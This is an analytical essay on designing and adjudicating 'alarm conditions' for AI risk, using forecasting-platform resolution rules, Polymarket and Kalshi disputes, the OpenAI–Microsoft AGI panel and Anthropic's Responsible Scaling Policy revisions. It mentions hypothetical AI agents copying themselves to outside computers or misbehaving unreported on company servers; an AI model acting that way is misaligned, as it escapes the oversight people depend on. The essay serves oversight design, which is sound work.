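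The agents started from 2,500 texts, most of them news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Drafts needed the top rating on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts. All were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and where they disagreed, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

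To check the result, an expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found that three should have been annulled. With a uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary annulled question and one imaginary valid question to the sample, the estimated annulment rate is (3 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The claim that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous is based on this estimate.

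Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. In their abstract they describe their system as exceeding Metaculus, but in their discussion they call the two rates comparable, which is safer because the interval just includes 8% and the two sets of questions are very different. The agents' questions lasted about three months at most, whereas some on Metaculus run for decades. As Gil notes in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a longer period gives the world more time to change in ways that stop a question from making sense. Metaculus also routinely annuls one half of every conditional pair. If the 8% includes those annulments, it overstates how many questions were faulty.

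We also shouldn't expect a 96% success rate from an alarm condition because its wording has to work when something like the event has happened. Many forecasting questions don't face that test. About 71% of the 1,499 questions resolved No, and an ambiguous question can still resolve smoothly if the awkward case never comes up. When FutureSearch hired outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions, they rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve, though some of the difference from 3.9% may be chance or excessive caution.

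The agents' verdicts were wrong on four of the 100 questions. That gives an error rate of 4.9% by the same formula, hence the paper's figure of roughly 95% accuracy. One error was a Yes that should have been a No, and another was the reverse. In the other two, the agents gave a verdict on a question that should have had none. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. All five annulments came from the tie-breaking agent. How often questions get no verdict therefore depends on the resolver as well as the drafting.

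The three questions that deserved annulment all failed because data was missing. A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and AI was not among the paper's 12 question topics. Still, missing data is the problem an AI developer can most easily cause.

Bosse and colleagues also found it hard to establish that something had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of reports was good evidence for a No. A lack of reports was weak evidence that nothing had been added to a US sanctions list, because newspapers might not cover additions. An agent's misbehaviour on a company's own servers is more like an addition to the sanctions list, because it could also go unreported.

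### Who gains when there is no verdict

Annulment is roughly fair to forecasters. Those who read the question well lose the points they would have earned, but nobody gets a bad score for a reasonable reading. An alarm condition has no such neutral outcome. It is meant to trigger a response, and no response follows unless someone declares that the event has happened, so "no verdict" has the same effect as "no alarm". A developer that wants to carry on can therefore do so for as long as the matter stays unclear, without having to show that its agent behaved.

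Such a developer could use several of Metaculus's grounds for annulment. It could keep the logs private so that outsiders can't reach a consensus, point to a second reading of the text, or replace the product that the condition named. Metaculus's list of assumptions that can fail also includes the expectation that an organisation will provide information about an event. Annulling a question when the organisation stays silent is reasonable on a forecasting site, but the same rule in an alarm condition would let a company cancel the alarm by withholding information.

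A company may have honest legal reasons to withhold logs. An unresolved condition can also hurt the company, since months of argument about missing logs could worry its customers more than a quick verdict would. But while the condition stays unresolved, whoever promised to act if it came true doesn't have to.

### What to do with a doubtful case

The remedies differ in how many false alarms they cause. Suppose the event happens in 100 of 1,000 invented cases. The evidence is clear in 60 of these and doubtful in 40. In another 50 cases, the event doesn't happen, but something looks enough like it to cause real doubt. Clear cases always get the right verdict. In doubtful cases, a judge who has to decide on the existing evidence is right 80% of the time, and an inquiry that gathers more evidence is right 90%.

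| Rule for doubtful cases | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| No verdict on listed grounds only (half of doubtful cases); a judge decides the rest | 76 | 5 | 24 |
| Alarm by default | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Redraft the condition | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Hold an inquiry, then decide | 96 | 5 | 4 |

An alarm's author can list the only permitted grounds for giving no verdict. The Manifold essay accepts N/A when the criteria provide for it in advance, as in an election market that resolves N/A if a candidate dies. The alarm's author might allow no verdict only if the named evaluator and the fallback source have both closed, or if two clauses contradict each other. A judge must then decide every other doubtful case, which produces the five false alarms in the table. The benefit depends on keeping the list short and leaving out anything the developer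 controls.

A ground for annulment that looks harmless in a forecasting question can go wrong in an alarm condition. The horse Forte was withdrawn from the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race, and two traders on Manifold disagreed about how to resolve a market on whether he would win. One thought it should resolve N/A, since bookmakers commonly void bets on horses that don't run, and the other thought the answer was plainly No. Either rule works for a horse race. But if the condition is that an AI model passes a test of dangerous abilities, and the developer withdraws the model on the morning of the test, both N/A and No let the developer avoid the alarm. Whoever drafts the condition should treat the withdrawal as a doubtful case that still needs an answer.

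A default verdict settles every doubtful case the same way. If the default is "no alarm", the result is the same as giving no verdict, though it is at least stated openly in the text. If the default is "alarm", a developer can no longer gain from doubt and has a reason to publish its logs. A serious drawback is that a third of the alarms in the table are then false. Anyone who wants an alarm, such as a rival company or a campaign group, can also gain by creating doubt. If they raise the number of doubtful non-events from 50 to 200, two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Like any condition prone to false alarms, this default suits only a response that imposes little burden.

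A narrower default would apply only when the developer holds records that could remove the doubt and has not released them to an agreed outsider within, say, 60 days. Suppose this is true of 30 of the 40 doubtful events but only 10 of the 50 doubtful non-events, because a company with a harmless explanation usually wants to show it. The other doubtful cases would get no verdict, leaving 90 real alarms, 10 false alarms and 10 missed events. The false alarms would come from companies that refused for another reason, such as protecting customers' data.

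The author could instead promise to publish a redrafted condition within a fixed time. This causes false alarms only if the new wording is too broad, but the event that exposed the fault gets no response. The developer can also lobby over the new text, as it can over any amendment. The promise also needs a penalty, or the author can let the deadline pass and the condition disappears. For example, the broader of the two disputed readings could apply until the new text is ready. This would put pressure on the author to finish, but it would cause some false alarms in the meantime.

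Letting doubt trigger an inquiry does best in the table, but 50 of the 90 inquiries concern events that never happened. Each inquiry takes money and staff time, and people who want to harass a developer can try to start one without grounds. The condition should therefore require a documented incident before an inquiry begins. If the promised response is urgent, the author also has to decide whether the agent keeps running during the inquiry. Suspending that one agent does much less damage than halting all of the developer's work if the doubt turns out to be unfounded.

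An inquiry can also end without an answer, so an alarm condition needs a closing date and a rule for that outcome. If the developer withheld relevant records, the alarm should stand by default. If it handed over everything and the investigators still can't tell whether the event happened, the drafter has to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed event, and should do so before anyone knows which company the choice will affect.

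## Who gives the verdict, and how disputes are settled

Every rule for a doubtful case needs somebody to apply it, and the forecasting platforms give that job to very different people.

| Resolver | Main evidence | How to object | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus administrators | The criteria and the sources they name | Complain to the administrators, who can change the verdict | No bets, but the site's reputation |
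| A Metaculus Resolution Council | The question and its criteria | No separate procedure | Depends on the members |
| Good Judgment staff | Credible news reports or a named source | Write to the company, whose decision is final | No bets, but the company's reputation |
| Holders of the UMA token, for Polymarket | The market's rules and evidence that users post | Stake money, twice, to force a vote | Many voters also trade on Polymarket |
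| Kalshi staff and a committee of its board | The contract's rules | No independent appeal | Fees and the company's standing with its regulator |

### Staff

Metaculus can leave verdicts to its own administrators because its 15-minute limit keeps most verdicts easy. An administrator usually looks up a figure or reads a few news reports, but those sources would not reveal why an AI agent rented servers.

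Metaculus lets users resolve their own questions only if the questions are private. Users can invite up to 19 other people to forecast on a private question, but the results don't count towards their public scores. An alarm author who judges their own condition has the same freedom, but also expects strangers to accept the verdict.

A forecaster who disagrees with a public verdict has to complain to the administrators who gave it. They can then re-resolve the question, which means replacing its official outcome. Metaculus describes the mistakes that can justify this as errors "given the information available at the time". Suppose the administrators declare in March that no AI agent copied itself to an outside computer. They can correct that verdict if they overlooked an evaluator's report from February. If the report comes out in May, the March verdict was right on the evidence available,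 and it is less clear that they would change it. Some questions avoid this doubt by promising a second resolution, for instance if an election's final count differs from the first call.

An alarm condition should also allow cases to be reopened when new evidence appears, because its readers care about what the agent did, not how careful the resolver was. But reopening cases can reward a party that holds back evidence. A developer could lose, release a favourable selection of its logs and demand a new verdict. The author can prevent this by barring parties from reopening a case with evidence they already had during the first hearing. The developer then couldn't use its own late logs, but logs leaked by a former employee would still count.

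GJ Open sometimes leaves a question open after the outcome seems known, so that its staff can confirm the answer. It may consult outside experts, but it keeps the final say. A company that resolves questions all year has a reason to use that power fairly, because forecasters who feel cheated will leave. Someone who writes a single alarm condition lacks this incentive. If they consult experts and keep the final say, they should at least publish the advice, so that readers can see when they went against it.

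### Councils

Metaculus uses a Resolution Council to make ambiguous resolutions less likely on questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% on the site by impact. The council is a person or group, named in advance in the resolution criteria, that chooses the outcome that best fits the question and its text. If a member can't serve, Metaculus may choose a replacement.

An alarm condition needs a council more than most forecasting questions do, because having no verdict has the same effect as having no alarm. Replacing members is the weak point. A question about 2040 may still be open after its original council members have left, and forecasters who studied one member's views may end up with a replacement who thinks differently. The author of an alarm condition should therefore name successors as well as the original members. A member who takes a job at an AI company must be replaced,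 as must one who dies or becomes too ill to serve.

In 2019 a project called Parallel Forecast started the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical knowledge of AI who would judge questions that no public source could settle. Its organisers gave the example of a prediction made in 2000 that by 2020 an AI could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. The prediction was very probably correct, because the methods behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, should work for Othello too. But nobody had built the Othello player, so the council would judge whether an attempt would have succeeded.

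It could also compare results on different benchmarks, or decide how much help from programmers counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge". For some questions it would give only an opinion, such as how plausible a research programme looked after three years. This last task is the least useful for an alarm, because the event that triggers the alarm would then be the judges' opinion itself, which nobody could check.

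The organisers said they could draw judges at random for each case. This would make lobbying harder, since an interested company wouldn't know whom to approach. But the judges were volunteers, and if too many requests came in, Parallel Forecast would choose which to accept, so the council might never judge a question that relied on it. It is unclear what later happened to the council, and anyone who named it in a condition in 2019 would now have to find out whether its request form is still answered. Asking the intended judges for a written commitment would reduce this risk, though the group could still dissolve.

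More judges make fewer mistakes if their errors are independent. If each of three judges is wrong in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or slightly under 3%. Three people who read the same misleading incident report will probably make the same mistake, so the real improvement is smaller. A panel, which OpenAI and Microsoft also chose for checking any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, has the further advantage that an interested party must win over two people instead of one.

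### Polymarket's procedure

Polymarket uses an optimistic oracle, a procedure that accepts a proposed outcome unless someone stakes money to challenge it. Polymarket describes these steps:

- A user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
- For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.
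- A challenge leads to a second proposal, with another two hours for objections.
- If someone challenges the second proposal too, users spend 24 to 48 hours posting evidence and arguing on the chat service Discord.
- Holders of the UMA token then vote for about 48 hours. The more tokens they hold, the more their votes count.

A market that nobody disputes resolves about two hours after the proposal. A dispute that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

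The winner of a challenge gets their own bond back and half of the loser's. A challenger gains $375 if right and loses their $750 bond if wrong. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected gain is 375*p* − 750(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 2/3. This discourages frivolous challenges, but it also means that nobody without a bet on the market has a financial reason to challenge a proposal with a 40% chance of being wrong.

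Most people who follow a disputed market do have a bet on it. Take a trader who holds 10,000 "Yes" tokens when someone proposes "No". The trader may have to challenge two proposals to force a vote, which puts $1,500 at risk. If the voters agree with the trader, the tokens pay $10,000 and the bonds bring in another $750. If they don't, the trader loses $1,500, and the tokens are worthless, as they would have been without a challenge. Ignoring what the tokens might sell for in the meantime, the challenges are worthwhile if the chance of success is above

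1,500 / (10,750 + 1,500) ≈ 0.12.

The same calculation gives about 0.2% for the trader who bought around 700,000 tokens in the Strategy market, so the bond hardly matters to anyone with that much to win.

A bond would also work badly for an alarm condition. If a developer announced that nothing alarming had happened, a $750 bond might stop a graduate student from objecting, while the developer could object to anything without noticing the cost. Requiring challengers to submit a document and a written reason would discourage empty objections without favouring the rich.

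The two-hour window works only if someone is watching. A market worth millions of dollars has traders awake at all hours, but an alarm condition may have no one checking it in the week before Christmas. If silence turned a developer's claim of "not met" into the official verdict, the developer could file the claim when no one was likely to object. It would be safer to let a documented claim that the condition has been met stand unless the developer objects within 30 days, because the developer is the one party sure to be paying attention. An objection would send the case to the resolver.

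### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Polymarket's documentation still gives the typical bond and the two-hour window, and still says that anyone can propose an outcome, but the system has changed. On 6 August 2025 UMA adopted a version that lets Polymarket adjust the bond, the challenge period and the list of permitted proposers more easily, according to Polymarket Guide. Only approved addresses can now propose an outcome, though anyone can still challenge one, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Inexperienced users had been proposing outcomes too early, so they lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days.

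Polymarket has also removed the vote from markets on whether a price will go up or down. The data service Chainlink supplies an average price at the start and another at the end, and the market resolves "Up" if the second is equal to or higher than the first. Nobody needs to challenge the result because there is nothing to interpret. An AI alarm condition based on a published benchmark score could work this way, but most of the events people fear can't be reduced to comparing two numbers.

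A larger change was due this autumn, when Polymarket planned to move new markets to rebuilt software that can take verdicts from UMA, Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the code that connects UMA to the new system, shows that much of the procedure depends on trusted people. UMA's team opens each request for a verdict and sets the bond and the length of the challenge period. An outcome becomes final only when an approved resolver records it, and the code does not limit how long a market can stay unresolved.

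OpenZeppelin also describes an odd feature that the new system keeps from the old one. After the first challenge, the token holders still rule on the original proposal, but the market's resolution depends on the replacement proposal instead. In principle, the token holders could reject a challenge while the market resolves in the challenger's favor.

Polymarket's own staff decided disputes until early 2022, when the company settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission over alleged violations of American rules and handed the job to UMA. According to Mint, relying on UMA's scattered token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform. Polymarket has occasionally overruled the token holders since. One clear advantage of the arrangement is that the company can avoid ruling on questions about itself. Bloomberg reported that when traders disagreed about whether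 Polymarket's American platform had gone live, the question went to a vote.

### Unclear words and interested voters

A verdict can be wrong because the text fits two outcomes, or because the people voting will profit from one of them. In many cases the ambiguous text is enough to explain the result, though losing traders tend to allege that the voters acted out of financial interest.

The market on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah was worded unclearly. Garrick Wilhelm lost his bet when 87% of the vote held that Israel's truce with the Lebanese government covered Hezbollah. A government's truce could reasonably be read as covering an armed group that fights from its territory, or as binding only those who agreed to it. A panel with no money at stake might have split over which reading was right.

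Other disputes have been about the meaning of a single word. In 2025 traders argued about whether the outfit President Zelensky of Ukraine wore to a NATO summit was a suit, and the market resolved "No". A later market depended on whether a livestreamer called Clavicular would make a "credible" announcement that he and his partner were expecting a baby. He made one, critics said it wasn't credible, and the token holders decided it was. Writers of AI conditions also tend to use the word "credible", and "a credible report of an AI attack" would produce the same argument.

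Voters in the Strategy market chose among interpretations of the text. Crypto Valley Journal lists the choices as "No" if the announcement had to come before the deadline, "Yes" if only the sale had to, and "Too Early" if the rules were too vague.

Large majorities in these votes are weaker evidence than they appear. UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, which rewards them for predicting the majority. UMA says this pushes them towards the correct outcome, and it does when the facts are plain, because each voter expects the others to see them. When the text is ambiguous, a voter who favours "No" but expects most people to vote "Yes" does better by voting "Yes". Voters then look for hints about how others will vote, such as a clarification from Polymarket. Some traders watch UMA.rocks, a service that votes with its members' pooled tokens and accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes.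 Majorities of 87% or 98.6% may partly reflect such hints.

The clearest warning about the voters themselves comes from a $7 million market in March 2025 on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, which resolved "Yes" before the two governments had signed one. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle it in a questionable way, and Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* treats it as a forerunner of the 2026 disputes. If a simple majority decides, someone with 25% of the votes needs just over a third of the remaining votes to win. Even if those votes split 60 to 40 against them, they would win with 55% of the total.

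The Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint republished looked for this problem more widely. Over the year before May 2026, it linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes, more than 300 in all, at least one voter had money on the market they were voting on. The ten largest wallets held over half of the votes in most disputes. These figures show that voters with a stake have many opportunities to influence results, but not how often they changed one. A single small holder with a bet usually won't change the result. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money.

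A member of UMA.rocks's voting committee who calls himself Scout openly defended betting on disputed markets while taking part in the votes, and acknowledged that he did so routinely. UMA.rocks had dismissed him in April over alleged market manipulation, which he denied. He argued that voters with nothing at stake spend five minutes at most on research, while those with a bet have a reason to find the best answer. He is probably right that a bet makes voters work harder, but a trader who holds "Yes" tokens profits most from looking for arguments for "Yes". A fixed fee, paid whatever the verdict, would give voters a reason to do the research without biasing them toward one answer.

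Ambiguous wording also does more harm when voters have a stake in the outcome. In The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, the analyst Eric Conner accuses large token holders of using ambiguous rules to resolve markets incorrectly. A lawsuit covered by Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, also alleges that the process is open to manipulation. Whether or not those accusations are fair, ambiguous wording gives interested voters a plausible justification for a vote that clear wording would show to be obviously false. An alarm author who can't find a fully disinterested resolver should therefore put even more work into the wording.

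### Kalshi and the death of Khamenei

Kalshi's staff decide how its markets settle. If an outcome is ambiguous or disputed, the Outcome Review Committee, a committee of the company's board, can make a binding decision, and traders have no independent body to appeal to. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* adds that Kalshi can settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve.

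On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi ran markets on whether he would leave office by certain dates, and people who had bet "Yes" expected a dollar per contract. Kalshi instead paused trading and later settled at the last price before his death, citing an exception for deaths in the market's rules. If that price had been 40 cents, a "Yes" contract would have paid 40 cents instead of a dollar, and a "No" contract 60 cents instead of nothing.

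The traders brought a class action in a federal court in California. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* reports that they argued death was the likeliest way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office and that Kalshi knew it. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that the exception kept the rules simple. According to OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death*, the company's deeper reason is that paying out on a death could give someone a motive to kill. Kalshi also reimbursed users, reportedly spending about $2.2 million.

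The amount at stake is uncertain. OutKick puts the bets at $54 million, the same figure as in the lawsuit, but DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* gives a trading volume of about $21.7 million. The figures may cover different contracts, since the lawsuit refers to a deadline of 1 March and OutKick to one of 1 April.

Kalshi's exception existed before the event. But on 2 March, two days after the strikes, Kalshi filed a rulebook amendment that explicitly authorised settlement at the last price before a death and let the Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if necessary. The amendment suggests that the older text left room for argument. The headline was also much broader than the fine print, which excluded one of the most likely ways for the event to happen.

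Kalshi had good reasons for not paying people when someone dies. The problem is that it wrote the contract, applied the exception, amended the rulebook and made the final decision on complaints. An AI developer that decides whether its own alarm condition has been met would be in the same position, but with a stronger interest in the answer, because it would have to carry out the response it had promised.

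### A judge chosen too late

Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris seem to have turned to an arbiter for their cultured-meat bet only when its wording proved unclear. By then the deadline was close, and each could work out which meaning of "restaurant" or "regularly sells" would win him the bet. Each could also guess how a proposed arbiter would read those words, or ask. When they made the bet in 2016, nobody knew whether the doubtful case would be a members' club, a market stall or a restaurant that served the dish once a month, so an arbiter's views on restaurants would have given neither man an obvious advantage.

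The arbiter, who was chosen late, also had to tighten the terms, and so was still drafting the bet while judging it. Two people who want to settle amicably can accept that, but a developer facing an expensive pause has no reason to, because it can gain time by objecting to each proposed arbiter.

### A resolver for an alarm condition

An author could add a clause like this to the criteria:

"[Three named people] decide by majority whether this condition has been met. Each has agreed in writing to serve. The next person on [a published list] replaces any member who dies, resigns, fails to respond for 14 days or takes money from an AI developer. The panel publishes its verdict and reasons within 60 days of receiving a documented claim. Anyone may appeal once, within 30 days, to [a second named panel]. That panel has another 60 days to decide, and may change the verdict only if the first panel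 misread the text or overlooked evidence."

Finding three people with no stake is the hardest part. Many who understand AI agents well enough to read their logs work for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Researchers at campaign groups also have a stake, since an alarm would help their cause. Anyone who has publicly predicted the event, or ridiculed the idea, will want to be proved right. The clause excludes only people with financial ties to developers, which are the easiest interest to check. To balance the other interests, the author could let a critic of AI companies choose one member and a developer another, and have those two choose the third. This can work before the event for the same reason it would have worked in 2016. All three should receive the same fee whichever verdict they reach, and the author should set the money aside at the start so that nobody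 can influence the panel by threatening to withhold it.

Missing the deadline needs a consequence, or the panel can leave a case open for as long as a Polymarket market can stay unresolved. If the panel gives no verdict within 60 days, the case could go to the people next on the list, who would have 30 days to decide it. Treating a missed deadline as a verdict of "not met" would reward a developer for answering the panel's letters slowly.

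Published reasons let readers tell whether the panel misread the condition or got the facts wrong. If the panel writes only "not met", an outsider can't tell whether it thought the agent had copied nothing or that copying the program alone didn't count. The second panel couldn't tell either, so it could do little with its limited power to intervene. Publishing reasons may expose confidential details of a developer's security, so the panel may have to withhold some evidence, but it can still state which clause decided the case.

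Limiting the appeal to specific errors can leave fewer wrong verdicts than a complete rehearing. Suppose the first panel is wrong in 100 of 1,000 hypothetical cases, the losing side always appeals, and the second panel is as accurate as the first. In a complete rehearing, the second panel corrects 90 of the 100 wrong verdicts but also overturns 90 of the 900 correct ones, so 100 verdicts are still wrong. If it may only correct specific errors, it might correct 60 of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturn 18 of the correct ones, leaving 58 wrong. The result depends on how well the second panel keeps to its limits. Further appeals would mostly cause delay. If each hearing took 60 days, a developer allowed three appeals could put off a final verdict for eight months, and by then it may have replaced the model.

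## What protects a forecasting question but not an alarm condition

When a forecasting platform resolves a question, scores or payouts follow, and both sides have a reason to insist on a fair reading of the text. An alarm condition usually has neither protection, and a panel can only declare that it has been met. Borrowing only the platforms' wording rules therefore helps the author of an alarm condition less than those rules help forecasters.

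### Who loses from a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict on a forecasting question costs somebody money or points whichever way the resolver errs, so somebody has a reason to object.

The losses at stake in an alarm condition are concentrated on the developer but spread thinly across the public. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $500 million and reduce a risk by an amount worth $1,000 to each of a million people. The pause would be worth $1 billion, twice its cost. But none of the million would spend more than $1,000 to contest a wrong verdict of "not met", and most would leave it to others, while the developer could spend millions contesting a correct verdict of "met". Campaign groups reduce this imbalance, though some would also welcome a false alarm.

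A deposit could give someone a financial stake in a ruling against the developer. The developer might place $20 million with a foundation, which would pay it to named safety researchers if the panel ruled that the condition had been met, and otherwise return it at the deadline. The researchers would then read the logs as closely as the developer's lawyers would. They would also have a motive to exaggerate, so none of them could sit on the panel.

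Forecasters can also count on somebody to close the question, even if only by annulling it. A written agreement with a panel can create the same duty for an alarm condition, as long as outsiders can bring a claim.

The author of an alarm condition can back out by taking down a web page, but forecasting sites make backing out harder. GJ Open doesn't let forecasters delete a forecast, because some would do so once they saw a bad score coming. Metaculus usually records any change to an open question in the text and the comments, so the question's author can't easily back out either.

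A forecasting question's consequence is also automatic. A computer calculates the forecaster's score, and nobody has to decide whether the forecaster deserves it. But once an alarm condition is met, the promised pause happens only if people choose to accept the loss from pausing.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract with several of these protections. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that, for many years, a clause in their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even a clairvoyant would have trouble judging whether a system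 met this definition, because "highly", "outperform" and "most" are vague.

In 2023, the companies reportedly added a numerical requirement that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information. Willison quotes the report as requiring only the "ability" to generate the profits. That wording brings back some of the vagueness, because OpenAI could claim the ability before earning the money.

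Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). As *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* points out, OpenAI had an incentive to announce AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms:

- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration.
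- Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would remain the only one through which outside software could use OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period.
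- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 in any case, and would cover models built after AGI.

The contract gave two rich companies opposing interests in whether AGI had been reached, left the decision to an outside panel and attached consequences to it. The fixed dates also limited how much either company could gain by disputing the decision. But the announcement didn't list the panel's members or any criteria for recognising AGI.

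Under the published terms, the panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. That made sense when OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and the danger was declaring too early. A developer facing an alarm condition usually loses by declaring that the condition has been met, so the same procedure might never start.

The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. According to Willison, the companies said on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive.

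Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. They are probably right, since none of the terms OpenAI listed still depends on AGI. However, OpenAI didn't say outright that it had abolished the panel, and its announcement doesn't mention the research methods, which were also tied to the panel's verdict.

The contract protected each company from the other, but the two could still change it together, and in April they did. That is normal for a business agreement, but an alarm condition is supposed to protect people who haven't signed it. If a developer and its cloud provider signed a clause requiring them to halt a dangerous model, they could also agree to drop the clause when both were making money from the model. Requiring an outside body's consent to any change would make this harder.

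### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could change its commitment without another company's consent. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had the form of an alarm condition: if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't introduce those safeguards in time.

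Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter measures for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry, explaining that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Two narrower promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has or is about to have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can argue convincingly that its catastrophic risks are contained, Anthropic will also delay until its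 own precautions are as good. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases and expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company can't keep the overall risk low. It argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that governments have been slow to act and that a single company may be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

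Anthropic also found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Clearer wording would not have protected Anthropic's pledge to pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it introduced the safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The pledge it dropped was to pause at higher levels that it had not yet reached. Even if the threshold for those levels had been perfectly clear, Anthropic could still have deleted the pledge shortly before a pause was due.

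The policy's rules allow this. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect.

Anthropic had weakened a consequence before, in October 2024, when it decided that an AI system's ability to copy itself and adapt without help would no longer automatically trigger higher safety standards. A system with that ability would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for the stricter standard. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has issued four more versions, the latest on 8 July 2026.

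Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. They also think a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, but Williams and Freund doubt that admitting a high risk in a report while defending a release would have the same effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise, and they want Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation if competition is the problem.

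They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than retaining a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could bring costly safeguards or a pause.

This is a good defence of the new policy, but it doesn't fully answer people who feel misled by the old one. Earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause. Its first form applied only in an extreme emergency, and its second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The clause was in a footnote, so the policy was like a forecasting question whose headline is stronger than its fine print. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct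 the impression that its pledge was binding.

An author who would pause only if competitors did the same should say so in the headline. "We will pause at this threshold unless a competitor is within six months of it" is a weaker promise, but its author has one less reason to withdraw it later. The condition could also require a year's notice before any weakening takes effect, unless an outside panel agreed to an earlier date. A year would give critics time to respond, but it is a long time to keep a promise that has become harmful, which is when the panel's power to shorten the wait would matter most.

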